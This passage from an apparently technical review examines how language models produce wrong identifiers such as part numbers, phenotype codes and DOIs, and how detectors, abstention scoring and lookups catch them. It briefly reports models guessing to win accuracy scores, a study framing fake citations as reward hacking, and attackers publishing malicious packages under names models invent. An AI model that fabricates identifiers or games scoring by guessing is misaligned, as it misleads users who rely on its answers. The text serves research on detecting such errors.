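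### When the subject is familiar and the code is not

Phenotype codes are a hard case for signals that respond to a name, just as they would be for cue familiarity. A "known" feature would probably be active for "tremor" whether or not the model knew the code, so it would give almost no warning of a wrong code.

Signals read at the end of the question could do better, because the hidden state there can also depend on which detail the question asks for. Kadavath and colleagues read their signal at this point. Ferrando and colleagues also found a feature that, read just before the start of the answer, separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.732. They tested it on questions about films, cities and songs that the model had not declined to answer. In ordinary text, the feature is active on phrases about undisclosed information, such as "for reasons unknown", so it may be a more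 general sign of missing information than the features that respond to names.

But a signal at the end of the question can score well simply by recognising that the question asks for a code. Suppose a test has 100 general questions about diseases, of which the model gets 90 right, and 100 questions about their codes, of which it gets 10 right. Now take a signal that is high for every general question and low for every code question. A random correct answer has a 90% chance of being general, and a random wrong answer has a 90% chance of being a code. The signal therefore ranks them correctly 81% of the time, ties 18% of the time and gets them the wrong way round 1% of the time. Counting ties as half, its AUROC is

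$$0.81 + \frac{0.18}{2} = 0.90$$

The signal has an excellent score, but it can't distinguish codes the model can recall correctly from codes it can't. Used as a warning, it would send every code question to a lookup. That might be a sensible rule, but applying it doesn't require reading hidden states.

A fair test would measure the AUROC separately for each kind of identifier, using only phenotype codes or only order numbers from one manufacturer. It should include many familiar subjects with unknown codes. For phenotype codes, the signal would also have to improve on predictions made from the exposure counts and other published facts. A benefit might be easier to show for part numbers, because nobody has published a comparable predictor for them.

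## Signals while the identifier is being written

A signal read at the end of the question is the same whether the model goes on to write LM317 or LM337. Once the model starts writing, software can also look at the probability of each token, compare repeated answers, read the hidden states at the identifier's tokens, or ask the model how confident it is. If a signal arrives before the identifier is complete, the software can stop the model partway. A later signal helps only if the software holds back the finished identifier until it has checked.

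### Token probability

Token probabilities are a by-product of writing, so this signal costs almost nothing, although many commercial providers don't reveal the numbers. To get one score for an answer of $n$ tokens, researchers often use the length-normalised probability, which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

$$\bar{P} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i\right)^{1/n}$$

If a code takes eight tokens, seven with a probability of 0.99 and one with a probability of 0.40, its length-normalised probability is 0.88, which looks reassuring. But the probability of the whole string is $0.99^7 \times 0.40 = 0.37$, so the model is more likely to write something else.

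Correcting for length makes sense for sentences, because a long answer can be worded in many ways and each has a low probability. An identifier usually has one correct form, and every token has to be right. Correcting for length then makes a doubtful digit harder to detect, because the predictable, fixed parts of the format raise the overall score.

| Token probabilities | Length-normalised | Whole string | Lowest token |
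|---|---|---|---|
| One at 0.99, one at 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Seven at 0.99, one at 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Eight at 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.36 | 0.88 |

The first two codes are about equally doubtful, but a cut-off of 0.8 on the length-normalised score would flag only the short one. The problem disappears if all the codes have the same number of tokens, because the average and the product then rank them in the same order. The third row is a reason to keep the product as well as the lowest token probability, because when the doubt is spread evenly, no single token has an especially low probability.

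The token with the lowest probability shows where the model is uncertain. In the invented LM317 example, the model gave the digit 1 a probability of 55% and the digit 3 a probability of 43%, while every other token was above 95%. The software can read these probabilities before it selects the digit, so it can stop at "LM3" or look up both LM317 and LM337.

A low-probability token is weaker evidence of an error in ordinary prose than in an identifier. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) lists the words that most often had low probabilities in models' written reasoning, and many were interchangeable openers such as "Okay" and "Alright". Identifiers have fewer synonyms, but a model that is unsure whether to write LM317KCS or LM317KCSE3 isn't at risk of a serious error, because both are part numbers for the same chip.

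Wrong tokens also don't always have low probabilities. *Digitizing Nepal's Written Heritage* (2025) reports a test in which a model transcribing old handwriting got 941 tokens wrong. Only 236 of these, about a quarter, counted as low-confidence, and the right token was among the model's top three for 127 of those 236. The model was reading text rather than recalling it, but one wrong character matters in transcription as it does in an identifier.

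*Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) comes closer to the problem of finding one bad token in an otherwise correct string. It tested models that revise a whole text at once, instead of writing from left to right, on programs with deliberately inserted errors. One model, Dream-7B, assigned much lower confidence on average to wrong tokens than to right ones, but the token with the lowest confidence was wrong only 9.4% of the time. A large average difference therefore doesn't guarantee that the lowest-confidence token is wrong, though the search is harder in a program because it has far more tokens than an identifier.

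A complete identifier that belongs to something else may contain no low-probability tokens. Liu and colleagues cite Simhi and colleagues, who found high-certainty errors consistently across models and tasks.

### Agreement between repeated answers

Software can also ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. The best-known version is semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, building on work by Kuhn and colleagues from the year before. It groups answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer, and then measures how spread out the groups are:

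$$H = -\sum_{c} p(c) \ln p(c)$$

Here $p(c)$ is the share of the answers in group $c$. If all the answers agree, $H$ is 0.

Grouping answers by meaning is the wrong step for identifiers. A second language model usually does the grouping by judging whether each of two answers implies the other. To compare HP:0001337 with HP:0001336, it would need to know what both codes stand for, which is the kind of knowledge in doubt. If it judged them close enough, it would put a correct code and a near miss in the same group.

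Suppose ten answers contain HP:0001337 six times, HP:0001336 three times and HP:0001251 once. With exact matching, $H$ is 0.90. If the judge merges the first two codes, $H$ falls to 0.33 and no longer reflects the uncertainty about the last digit. Exact matching should still ignore differences that don't matter, such as a space or a web address in front of a DOI.

The entropy is calculated for the question as a whole, so in this example it is 0.90 whether the user sees the code that came up six times or the one that came up once. A better score for a particular string is the share of answers that match it exactly, which here is 60% or 10%.

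If the model replies with the identifier alone and the software samples at the model's own probabilities, a string's expected share of the samples is the product of its token probabilities. The eight-token code with a probability of 0.37 would come up in about 37 of 100 samples. Sampling therefore adds little information when the probabilities are available. It is more useful when a provider hides them, or when the model reasons first and can reach the same code through different reasoning.

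The samples can be drawn before the answer is finished. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) tested semantic entropy on long texts by cutting the text just before a name or date and drawing ten continuations from there. Software could do the same before a part number, but it would have to generate the number ten extra times.

This check misses a code that is wrong in the same way every time. Yuan and colleagues found that when Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented a name for an agent skill, it gave the same name in all ten runs in 53% of cases, so $H$ is 0 in those cases. One of these names was "evernote-debug-bund", a near miss for "evernote-debug-bundle" that the check would have marked as certain. The open models in the same test gave their most frequent invented name only 1.5 to 2.0 times in ten, so the check would work much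 better for them.

Comparing different models catches some of these repeated errors. If software accepted a skill name only when at least two of Yuan and colleagues' 12 models and agents had produced it, it would reject 92.8% of the distinct invented names and keep 44.8% of the real ones. Invented names shared by more than one system came up more often than the others and made up 15.3% of all invented recommendations, so the rule would block about 85% of those recommendations. It would still accept "classification-model-builder", which six models independently invented.

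*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), an audit of ten commercial models, proposes a similar check for references. It found that keeping only references that several models gave, or that one model gave repeatedly for the same prompt, reduced the rate of invented ones.

### Probes on the identifier's own tokens

Obeso and colleagues trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as a model writes them. They had models write long, detailed answers to thousands of questions. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each name, date, number or citation in the answers and marked it as supported, unsupported or impossible to verify. The probes learned to tell the supported items from the other two groups.

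Each probe takes the hidden state at every token from a layer near the end of the model and gives the probability that the token belongs to an invented item. An item's score is the highest score among its tokens. Part of the training rewards the probe for giving at least one token in a wrong item a high score, because in a phrase like "born in 2002" only the last two digits may be wrong. This suits identifiers, where a single digit may be the only error.

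A stronger version also trains small additions to the model's weights, known as LoRA. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Signal | Long factual answers | Medical answers | Trivia | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Simple probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Probe with LoRA | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

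The signal transfers to material outside the probes' training data, which included no medical test questions or mathematics. Probes trained only on long answers worked almost as well on trivia as probes trained on trivia, but on long answers, the trivia-trained probes scored about 0.10 lower in AUROC than those trained on long answers.

The trivia column is most like a request for a part number, but its scores are probably too high. Obeso and colleagues asked each trivia question five times and kept only those that the model got right every time or wrong every time. That removes questions where a right and a wrong answer compete, like the one where LM317 has a 52% chance and LM337 has 40%. Even on this easier test, the simple probe isn't always the best choice. For the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 0.92, compared with 0.94 for a measure of how spread out the token probabilities were.

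The labels are noisy too. A human checker agreed with 42 of 50, and in a separate test with inserted errors, Claude missed about a fifth of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items. More importantly for near misses, Claude was instructed to look for clear inventions, not "errors due to small technicalities". It could have labelled a DOI with one wrong digit as supported, and the probe would then have learned to ignore such errors.

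Obeso and colleagues also ran probes on text written by another model. The AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on text from the probe's own model. This suggests that the probe mostly detects items that conflict with what the reading model has learned, rather than a trace of how the writing model recalled them. If so, a model could detect a near miss only if it had some knowledge of the correct code.

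As a demonstration, Obeso and colleagues stopped the model whenever a token's score passed 0.5 and replaced the answer with "I don't know". On a set of hard factual questions, this reduced Llama 3.3 70B's wrong answers from about 55 per 100 questions to about 9, but it also reduced right answers from 21 to 10.

The flag's timing matters more for a code than for a paragraph. The hidden state at a token exists only after the software has selected that token, so a probe can't prevent the wrong digit. *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (2026) describes a later monitor that raised its flag an average of 1.2 tokens after an error began. Its precision was 71.8% and its recall 68.4% on the tokens of invented items. If the tokeniser splits the tremor code into 000, 133 and 7, and the model gets 133 wrong, the code is already complete when the flag arrives one token later. The monitor can stop the model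 from building further sentences on the error, but the user will see the wrong code unless the software briefly delays displaying it.

Other recent detectors need the whole item. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses one probe to find where an item begins and ends, and a second to classify the complete item as invented or not. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) distinguishes probes that read hidden states before the answer from those that read them after the answer is finished. Two detectors with similar scores may therefore be useful at different times.

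The way researchers score these detectors can also hide near misses. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) counts how many wrong tokens a detector finds, using labels from a large model such as GPT-5, so an invented phrase of twenty tokens counts twenty times as much as one wrong digit.

#### DOIs and references

The closest evidence on identifiers comes from *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (Chen, Quan and colleagues, 2026), in which nine open models wrote 108,000 references on computer science topics from memory. Qwen2.5-32B got 53% to 55% of its DOIs right, and the other models got 6% to 39%. Chen and colleagues then trained probes on Qwen's hidden states, one for each field of the reference, and tested them on topics not used in training.

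The probe on the DOI's tokens had an AUROC of about 0.88, and it was about as accurate in the early layers as in the late ones. Early layers mostly encode which tokens are present, so part of the signal may come from the text itself. If DOIs with one publisher's prefix are usually right and those with another's are usually wrong, a probe can score well by detecting the prefix. A classifier trained only on the text of the DOI would be a good baseline.

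When Chen and colleagues applied a probe trained on one field to another, its AUROC fell to between 0.46 and 0.59, so a probe that detects wrong authors is almost useless for detecting wrong DOIs. They also found 30 neurons linked to wrong DOIs. Amplifying these neurons fourfold cut DOI accuracy from 54.6% to 38.1%, but switching them off raised it only to 55.2%. With about 100 references in each condition, that gain is too small to be meaningful.

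*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) found a similar failure to transfer in Tülu 3 8B. A probe that distinguished true from false general statements with an AUROC of 0.947 scored 0.434 at distinguishing real from fabricated citations, no better than probes trained on shuffled labels. A probe trained on citations scored 0.886 on citations from new questions. The test covered 4,587 citations.

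Naboulsi also checked whether the citation probe was only detecting hard questions. He estimated difficulty roughly, by how often a related model offered any citation for the question. A probe trained to predict this estimate scored only 0.522 at separating fabricated from real citations. The estimate has just five levels, so it is a weak control, but the gap between the two probes' scores is large enough that difficulty is unlikely to fully explain the citation probe's result.

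This probe averages the hidden states over the whole citation, so it can flag a citation only after the model has written it. Naboulsi also counts a wrong detail as an ordinary error if the citation still points to the intended work, so many near misses would be labeled "real" in the data.

These results suggest that a probe for part numbers needs part numbers in its training data. Obeso and colleagues' probes transferred to mathematics, but their training data was much more varied than a single field of a reference.

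### Stated confidence

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models just report their token probabilities when users ask how sure they are. Gemma 3 27B answered trivia questions and then rated its confidence using one of ten classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

They found that the model forms its confidence before it reaches the place where it has to state it:

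1. At the line break just after the answer, the model gathers information from the answer's tokens, mostly in layers 21 to 25 of 62.
2. Later layers carry this information to the final colon of the prompt, where the rating begins.
3. The model turns it into a word or number.

The clearest evidence comes from swapping hidden states between questions. Kumaran and colleagues took the hidden state at the line break from a low-confidence question and put it into a high-confidence one. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer were unchanged. Swaps between two high-confidence questions had much less effect. Changing the hidden state just before the answer, which determines the answer's first token, did not change the rating.

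Stated confidence also reflects more than token probability. Six summaries of the answer's token probabilities, including the average and the lowest, together explained 10% of the variation in confidence, while the hidden state at the line break explained 38%. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question. If that is right, stated confidence might catch errors that token probabilities miss, such as an LM337 given with high probability in answer to a question about positive voltages.

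Stated confidence is a richer signal than average token probability, but it predicted correct answers less well, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75. When Obeso and colleagues asked Llama models whether a particular sentence in their own answer contained an invention, the AUROC was 0.81 to 0.89 for trivia but 0.58 to 0.68 for long answers. Models did no better than chance when judging skill names they had invented themselves.

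Reasoning before the judgment makes models more certain, but there is little evidence that it makes them more accurate. Kumaran and colleagues repeated some of their experiments with Magistral Small, a model that writes out its reasoning first. Its hidden states predicted its stated confidence increasingly well as the reasoning went on, and best at the last token, which shows how the confidence rating develops but not whether it is right.

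Fu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B solve mathematics problems and asked it at several points whether it could solve the problem correctly. As the solution got longer, the scores moved towards a firm yes or a firm no. The AUROC also rose, but it measures how well the early scores predict the model's own final verdict, so a model that became confident in a wrong answer as it reasoned would still score well. Liu and colleagues cite work by Lu and colleagues in which reasoning models similarly reinforced their errors by reflecting on them.

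Reasoning can help with the parts of an identifier that follow a rule. For example, a model might remember that the LM337 is the negative regulator and correct its answer. But reasoning can't produce the last four digits of the tremor code, so it would be a bad sign if the model became more certain of them after reasoning.

### Telling a near miss from the correct string

Most of the scores above could be high partly because the signals separate famous subjects from obscure ones. To catch a near miss, a signal must differ between the correct identifier and a near miss given in answer to the same question.

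| Signal | Earliest flag | Could it separate LM317 from LM337 for the same question? |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the question | Before the string | No |
| Token probability | Before the doubtful token | Yes, but it favours whichever string the model finds more likely |
| Agreement, as entropy | Before the string | No |
| Agreement, as share of matching answers | After the string | Same as token probability |
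| Probe on the identifier's tokens | Just after the wrong token | Possibly |
| Stated confidence | After the string | Possibly |

Token probability therefore scores the wrong string higher in the cases where the model usually gets the identifier wrong. Only the last two signals in the table could correct for this, and nobody has shown that they do.

None of these studies compares correct identifiers with versions that are wrong by one character. Chen and colleagues label each DOI as right or wrong, so a DOI with one wrong digit counts the same as a completely invented one. The other probes were trained on names, dates and whole citations, and Kumaran and colleagues used trivia and mathematics. There are no results for any of the signals on part numbers or pin labels.

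The missing test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could ask for each code 50 times and keep the questions where the model sometimes gives the right code and sometimes gives one that is a single character off. They would then calculate the AUROC for each question separately, so that differences in the subjects' fame could not raise it. A probe would be worth adding if it scored the right code above the wrong one even on questions where the model writes the wrong one more often.

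That test would exclude questions where the model gives the same wrong code every time. For those questions, researchers could insert the correct code into the text as if the model had written it, then compare its score with the score of the model's own answer. This would be a version of Hart's recognition test for models.

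## Deciding when to withhold, shorten or look up an identifier

A signal that an identifier is doubtful prevents an error only if the model or the software around it responds by withholding the identifier, giving a less specific answer or looking the identifier up. People answering from memory also decide whether to withhold an answer or make it less specific, and psychologists have measured how well they do this.

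### How people decide what to report

*Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy* (Koriat and Goldsmith, 1996) describes the decision in three steps. A person retrieves the best answer they can, estimates the probability that it is right, and reports it if that probability passes a threshold. The threshold depends on the reward for a right answer and the penalty for a wrong one.

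Koriat and Goldsmith score the result in two ways. Quantity is the share of all items that a person reports correctly, and accuracy is the share of reported answers that are correct. If five people were at the scene and a witness names three of them, quantity is 60% and accuracy is 100%. If the witness also names someone who wasn't there, accuracy falls to 75% but quantity stays at 60%.

Experiments from 1994 varied whether people could skip questions and how much an error cost them. Under the moderate incentive, a wrong answer cost as much as a right one earned. Under the high incentive, a single wrong answer cost them all their winnings.

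| Change | Accuracy | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
| From having to answer everything to being free to skip (moderate incentive) | +19 points | −3 points |
| From the moderate to the high incentive | +15 points | −13 points |

People removed many errors while losing only 3 points in quantity, a loss that was not statistically significant. When they removed more errors, they lost nearly as many points in quantity as they gained in accuracy. A quarter of the people under the high incentive made no errors.

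A simulation in the 1996 paper suggests why the cost rises. Suppose half of a person's candidate answers are right, and their confidence is well calibrated and spread evenly from 0 to 100%. If they report only answers above a threshold $c$, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1+c}{2}, \qquad \text{quantity} = \frac{1-c^2}{2}$$

Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.5 increases accuracy from 50% to 75% and lowers quantity by 12.5 points. Raising it again to 0.9 increases accuracy to 95% but lowers quantity by another 28 points. A person withholds mostly wrong answers at first, then mostly right ones as the threshold rises further.

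Deciding when to withhold, shorten or look up an identifier depends on confidence that differs between right and wrong answers. Someone who gives every answer a 50% chance of being right is perfectly calibrated if half of them are, but can't use those ratings to choose which answers to withhold. If they instead gave every right answer 41% and every wrong one 40%, they would be badly calibrated, yet a threshold between the two would remove every error. A signal inside a model can also be useful even if its values aren't true probabilities, as long as someone sets the threshold using answers already known to be right or wrong.

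### Giving a shorter answer

People can also make an answer less precise instead of withholding it. Goldsmith and Koriat (1999) extended the model to this choice, which they call control over "grain size". Their preliminary results suggested that people weigh the risk of being wrong against the need to be informative. Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer (2002) proposed that people give the most precise answer that still passes their confidence threshold.

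Part numbers suit this approach because some of their pieces are easier to remember or infer than others. A model that is confident about the chip but not the order number could write "LM317 in a TO-220 package" and leave out the suffix. If it is uncertain about the middle digit, "an adjustable regulator of the LM3x7 family" may be true even when the full number would be wrong. The description "adjustable regulator" is needed because LM3x7 also fits the LM307, which is an amplifier.

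Whether a shortened code is useful depends on how the vocabulary assigns codes. In the billing vocabulary ICD-10-CM, G25.0 is essential tremor and G25 is a group of related movement disorders, so the shorter code is still correct, although a hospital can't bill with it. The first digits of a phenotype code don't stand for a group of related signs, so "HP:0001" followed by blanks would give the user almost no information. In that case, the useful short answer is the name of the vocabulary and the term to search for.

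### When an answer is worth the risk

Kalai and colleagues proposed in 2025 that tests should tell a model what its errors cost. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns none, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is a threshold stated in the prompt. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, the expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero exactly when $p > t$. At $t = 0.75$ an error costs 3 points, and at $t = 0.9$ it costs 9. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for the first of these, but its own formula gives 3.) A model that is 80% sure therefore expects to gain 0.2 points by answering under the first rule and to lose 1 point under the second.

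The rule gives no partial credit, but it is easy to add some. In the invented example where the model gave LM317 a 52% chance and LM337 a 40% chance, suppose the answer "LM317 or LM337" earns half a point when it is true.

| Answer | Chance of being true | Expected score, $t = 0.75$ | Expected score, $t = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM317 | 52% | −0.92 | −3.80 |
| LM317 or LM337 | 92% | 0.22 | −0.26 |
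| "I don't know" | | 0 | 0 |

The shorter answer is the best choice under the first rule. Under the second rule, a 92% chance of earning half a point doesn't justify the risk of being wrong, so the model should withhold both answers.

Ordinary tests give no credit for "I don't know", so they reward guessing. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on a set of short factual questions. o4-mini answers nearly everything and gets more than three-quarters wrong, yet it scores slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer.

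They also gave the scoring rule to four leading models of 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four declined to answer more often as the threshold rose. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four still scored below zero, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

When the software asked each model twice and withheld answers that disagreed, GPT-5's score at a penalty of 1 rose from 0.18 to 0.30. The same method cut GPT-5's accuracy on the ordinary version of the test from 49% to 42%, which gives a developer who competes on accuracy a reason not to use it.

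### What abstention training has achieved

Training has made models decline more often, but has been less successful at making them decline for the right reasons. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested four small open models, each at three stages of training, on short factual questions. The models responded to being offered the option to abstain but almost ignored the threshold $t$. At $t = 0.75$, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of questions they declined from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the share slightly, by less than one point, when it should have raised it.

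Moon then trained one of the models, OLMo 3 7B, to follow the threshold. The training examples stated thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, and the model learned to answer only when its estimated chance of being right exceeded the stated threshold. It did not generalise well to a threshold of 0.3, where it should have answered more questions than at 0.5 but answered only 17%, compared with 31%.

A version trained on four thresholds correctly became more selective as the threshold rose, answering 64% of questions at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. At 0.75, it still scored no better than a model that declines every question. When told to reply in a few words, both versions answered about 93% of the questions at that threshold. That is a bad sign for identifiers, because people who want a part number often ask for only the number.

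The same training worked better on another model, Qwen2.5-7B, whose score at the untrained threshold of 0.75 rose from −0.054 to 0.088. Moon also cites work in which a single model that was told the penalty responded to it only weakly. When the penalty was high, models in that work that were each trained for one fixed penalty did better than a threshold applied from outside the model. A tool for ordering parts could use a model trained for one fixed penalty, since the cost of a wrong part doesn't change much from one request to the next.

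The software can also apply the threshold itself. Moon asked the model in a new chat whether its answer was correct, then used questions with known answers to convert the probability of "yes" into a chance of being right. Moon released only the answers whose estimated chance was above $t$. At $t = 0.75$, OLMo 3 scored slightly below zero when the conversion used 100 questions and slightly above zero when it used 200. Without the conversion it scored −0.887, because the model was far too confident.

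The conversion also has to come from questions similar to the ones it will be used on. When Moon set it using TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and applied it to PopQA, which has many questions about obscure subjects, the small models' scores averaged below zero at 0.75. A cut-off that works for package names could fail in the same way on order numbers.

### What a detector leaves behind

How much a detector helps depends on how many of the identifiers are wrong. Suppose a model writes 10,000 identifiers, 2,000 of them wrong, and a detector catches 70% of the wrong ones but also flags 10% of the right ones. Under the usual assumptions, these rates correspond to an AUROC of about 0.90, close to the best results for probes on names, dates and DOIs.

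The detector flags 1,400 wrong identifiers and 800 right ones, so 64% of its 2,200 flags are justified. It misses 600 errors, which make up 7.7% of the 7,800 identifiers it lets through. The same detector gives very different results at other error rates:

| Wrong before checking | Flagged out of 10,000 | Flagged identifiers that are wrong | Unflagged identifiers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
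| 2% | 1,120 | 12.5% | 0.7% |
| 20% | 2,200 | 64% | 7.7% |
| 50% | 4,000 | 87.5% | 25% |
| 91% | 6,460 | 99% | 77% |

The last row uses GPT-4o's error rate on phenotype codes. Most of the codes that pass the detector are still wrong, so it would be better to look up every code and skip the detector. In the top row, seven out of eight flags are false alarms, so users may start to ignore the flags.

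In the 20% case, withholding everything the detector flags raises accuracy from 80% to 92.3% and lowers quantity from 80% to 72%. Whether this is a good trade depends on the penalty for an error. At a penalty of 3 points, the average score per identifier rises from 0.20 to 0.54. At a penalty of 9, it rises from −1.00, which is worse than giving no identifiers at all, to 0.18.

If the software looks up the flagged identifiers instead, and always finds the right one, 9,400 of the 10,000 end up correct. The remaining 600 errors are unlikely to be a random sample, and probably include many cases in which the model recalled a neighbouring part's whole number with high confidence.

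### Checks from outside the model

A check digit is the cheapest outside check because it needs no database. It is an extra digit that anyone can calculate from the others. Phenotype codes don't have one, but suppose they used the rule for eight-digit barcodes. That rule multiplies the first seven digits by 3, 1, 3, 1, 3, 1 and 3, adds up the results, and chooses the eighth digit to bring the total to a multiple of 10. For the tremor code, 0001337, the sum is

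$$1 \times 1 + 3 \times 3 + 3 \times 1 + 7 \times 3 = 34$$

so the check digit is 6. If a model wrote 0001336 and then the 6, the sum would be 31 and the check would fail.

This rule catches any one wrong digit, and any swap of neighbouring digits except when the two differ by 5. Verhoeff's method catches every error of both kinds, which together made up about nine in ten of the human errors Verhoeff counted. SNOMED CT, another medical vocabulary, uses Verhoeff's method. A random wrong string still has a one in ten chance of passing either check.

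Check digits are much less effective when a model recalls the wrong item. The seizure code, 0001250, would have its own valid check digit, 8, and a model that recalled the whole code would probably recall the 8 too. A model that reasons before it answers could also calculate a valid digit for a code it had made up. DOIs and most manufacturers' part numbers have no check digit.

A stronger check is to search a registry or the maker's list for the string. This catches LM317KCSG3 but not LM337, which is a real part. It would also miss about two-thirds of guessed phenotype codes that begin with 000, because real codes fill most of that range.

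Software could also replace an invented string with the nearest real one. For LM317KCSG3, the nearest is LM317KCSE3, which differs by one character and is probably the intended part. But an invented phenotype code beginning with 000 has about 23 real codes one digit away, so edit distance can't identify the intended one.

Checking that a package name exists doesn't always catch an invented one. Zheng and colleagues point out that attackers can find out which names models tend to invent and publish malicious packages under them, so the invented names pass the check. Checking against an older copy of the registry would help, but it would also reject genuine new packages.

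A stronger check compares the identifier's registry record or datasheet with the request. For example, the record for HP:0001250 gives the term "seizure", which doesn't match a question about tremor. The datasheet for the LM337 describes a negative voltage regulator, which doesn't match a request for a positive one.

| Error | Check digit, if there were one | Existence test | Comparing the record with the request |
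|---|---|---|---|
| LM317KCSG3, which is not on the maker's list | Usually caught | Caught | Caught |
| LM337 for a positive supply | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| LM317 with the LM337's pin order | Missed | Missed | Caught, if the record covers the right package |

The comparison works only if the request contains enough detail. If someone asks for "an adjustable regulator" without giving the polarity, the LM337's record matches the request.

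### Prompts that barely helped

Better instructions and background material are easier to add than a check, but they did little to stop models from inventing Rust crates. Zheng and colleagues tried two such fixes on three open models. With retrieval, the software picked the five most relevant crates from the 10,000 most downloaded and added their names and descriptions to the prompt, along with a list of commonly misused standard-library names. With self-refinement, the model checked its own crate names and rewrote the code up to three times if it judged any to be invented.

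| Share of crate names that were wrong | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | OpenCoder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fix | 21.92% | 19.28% | 20.07% |
| Retrieval | 20.00% | 18.32% | 20.41% |
| Self-refinement | 18.66% | 17.06% | 17.76% |

Zheng and colleagues call the fixes ineffective in one place and the gains modest in another. Both descriptions are fair, since self-refinement removed between a tenth and a sixth of the errors and retrieval made one model slightly worse.

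Neither fix checked the model's final names against a registry. Retrieval offered five candidates, but the model could still write other names, and self-refinement relied on the same memory that had produced the error. Some of the wrong names also seem to come from the way the study extracted names from code, which no prompt could fix. Zheng and colleagues recommend a check that uses the registry, separates crates from parts of the standard library, and compares the code with the project's list of dependencies.

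### Lookups that worked

Lookup has worked well for web addresses. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, gave models a tool that requests each address and, if the page is missing, searches a web archive for an old copy. The models could test the links in their answers and replace the broken ones. On 435 questions, the share of links that led nowhere fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. (The figure for GPT-5.1 is doubtful, because the paper also classes 1.8% of its final links as probably invented.)

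The model has to act on the tool's results. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, called the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had already rejected, in some cases for up to 14 rounds, and 7.5% of its final links were dead. The tool also checks only whether a page exists, so a model replacing a dead link could pass the check with any live page, even one that doesn't support the claim.

For references, Rao and Callison-Burch tested a lookup that returns the whole record. Their tool takes a DOI, web address or title and fetches the publisher's entry, with no language model involved. They used it in two ways:

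- GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 could call the tool while they wrote the reference. This corrected 43.4% of the wrong fields and spoiled 4.8% of the right ones.
- The software fetched the record after the model had finished, checked that the titles roughly matched, and asked the model to revise its reference. Across all three models, this corrected 52.3% of the wrong fields and spoiled 0.8% of the right ones. The share of references with every field right rose from 50.9% to 78.3%.

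Rao and Callison-Burch credit the better result to separating the search from the revision. That probably helped, but the second method also had an easier search. According to their description, the software searched with the web address or DOI in the benchmark's own data, whereas in the first method the models had to find each paper themselves. The tool also supplied many of the entries that the study used as correct answers, which favours both methods. The 78.3% is therefore closer to what lookup can achieve when the right item is already known than to what a user with a vague description should expect.

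Real details from the wrong paper were the hardest errors to fix. When the models called the tool themselves, they corrected only 14.9% of these fields, compared with 49.2% of missing fields, because a search that starts from the wrong paper returns that paper's record. With the second method, GPT-5's correction rate for these fields rose from 15.1% to 57.1%. Part numbers would have the same problem. A search for "LM337" would return the LM337 even if a positive regulator was needed, so the software should search for "adjustable regulator, positive output" and copy the number it finds.

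A cheap lookup also raises the confidence a model needs to answer from memory. Suppose a lookup always finds the right identifier and costs $c$ points in time and money, while an error costs $L$ points. Answering from memory is then better only if

$$p > 1 - \frac{c}{1+L}$$

With $c = 0.05$ and $L = 3$, the model has to be 98.75% sure to answer from memory, compared with 75% when the only alternative is "I don't know". In the test where models called the tool themselves, 11.1% of lookups found nothing. If the software withholds the identifier in those cases, the required confidence is still about 96%.
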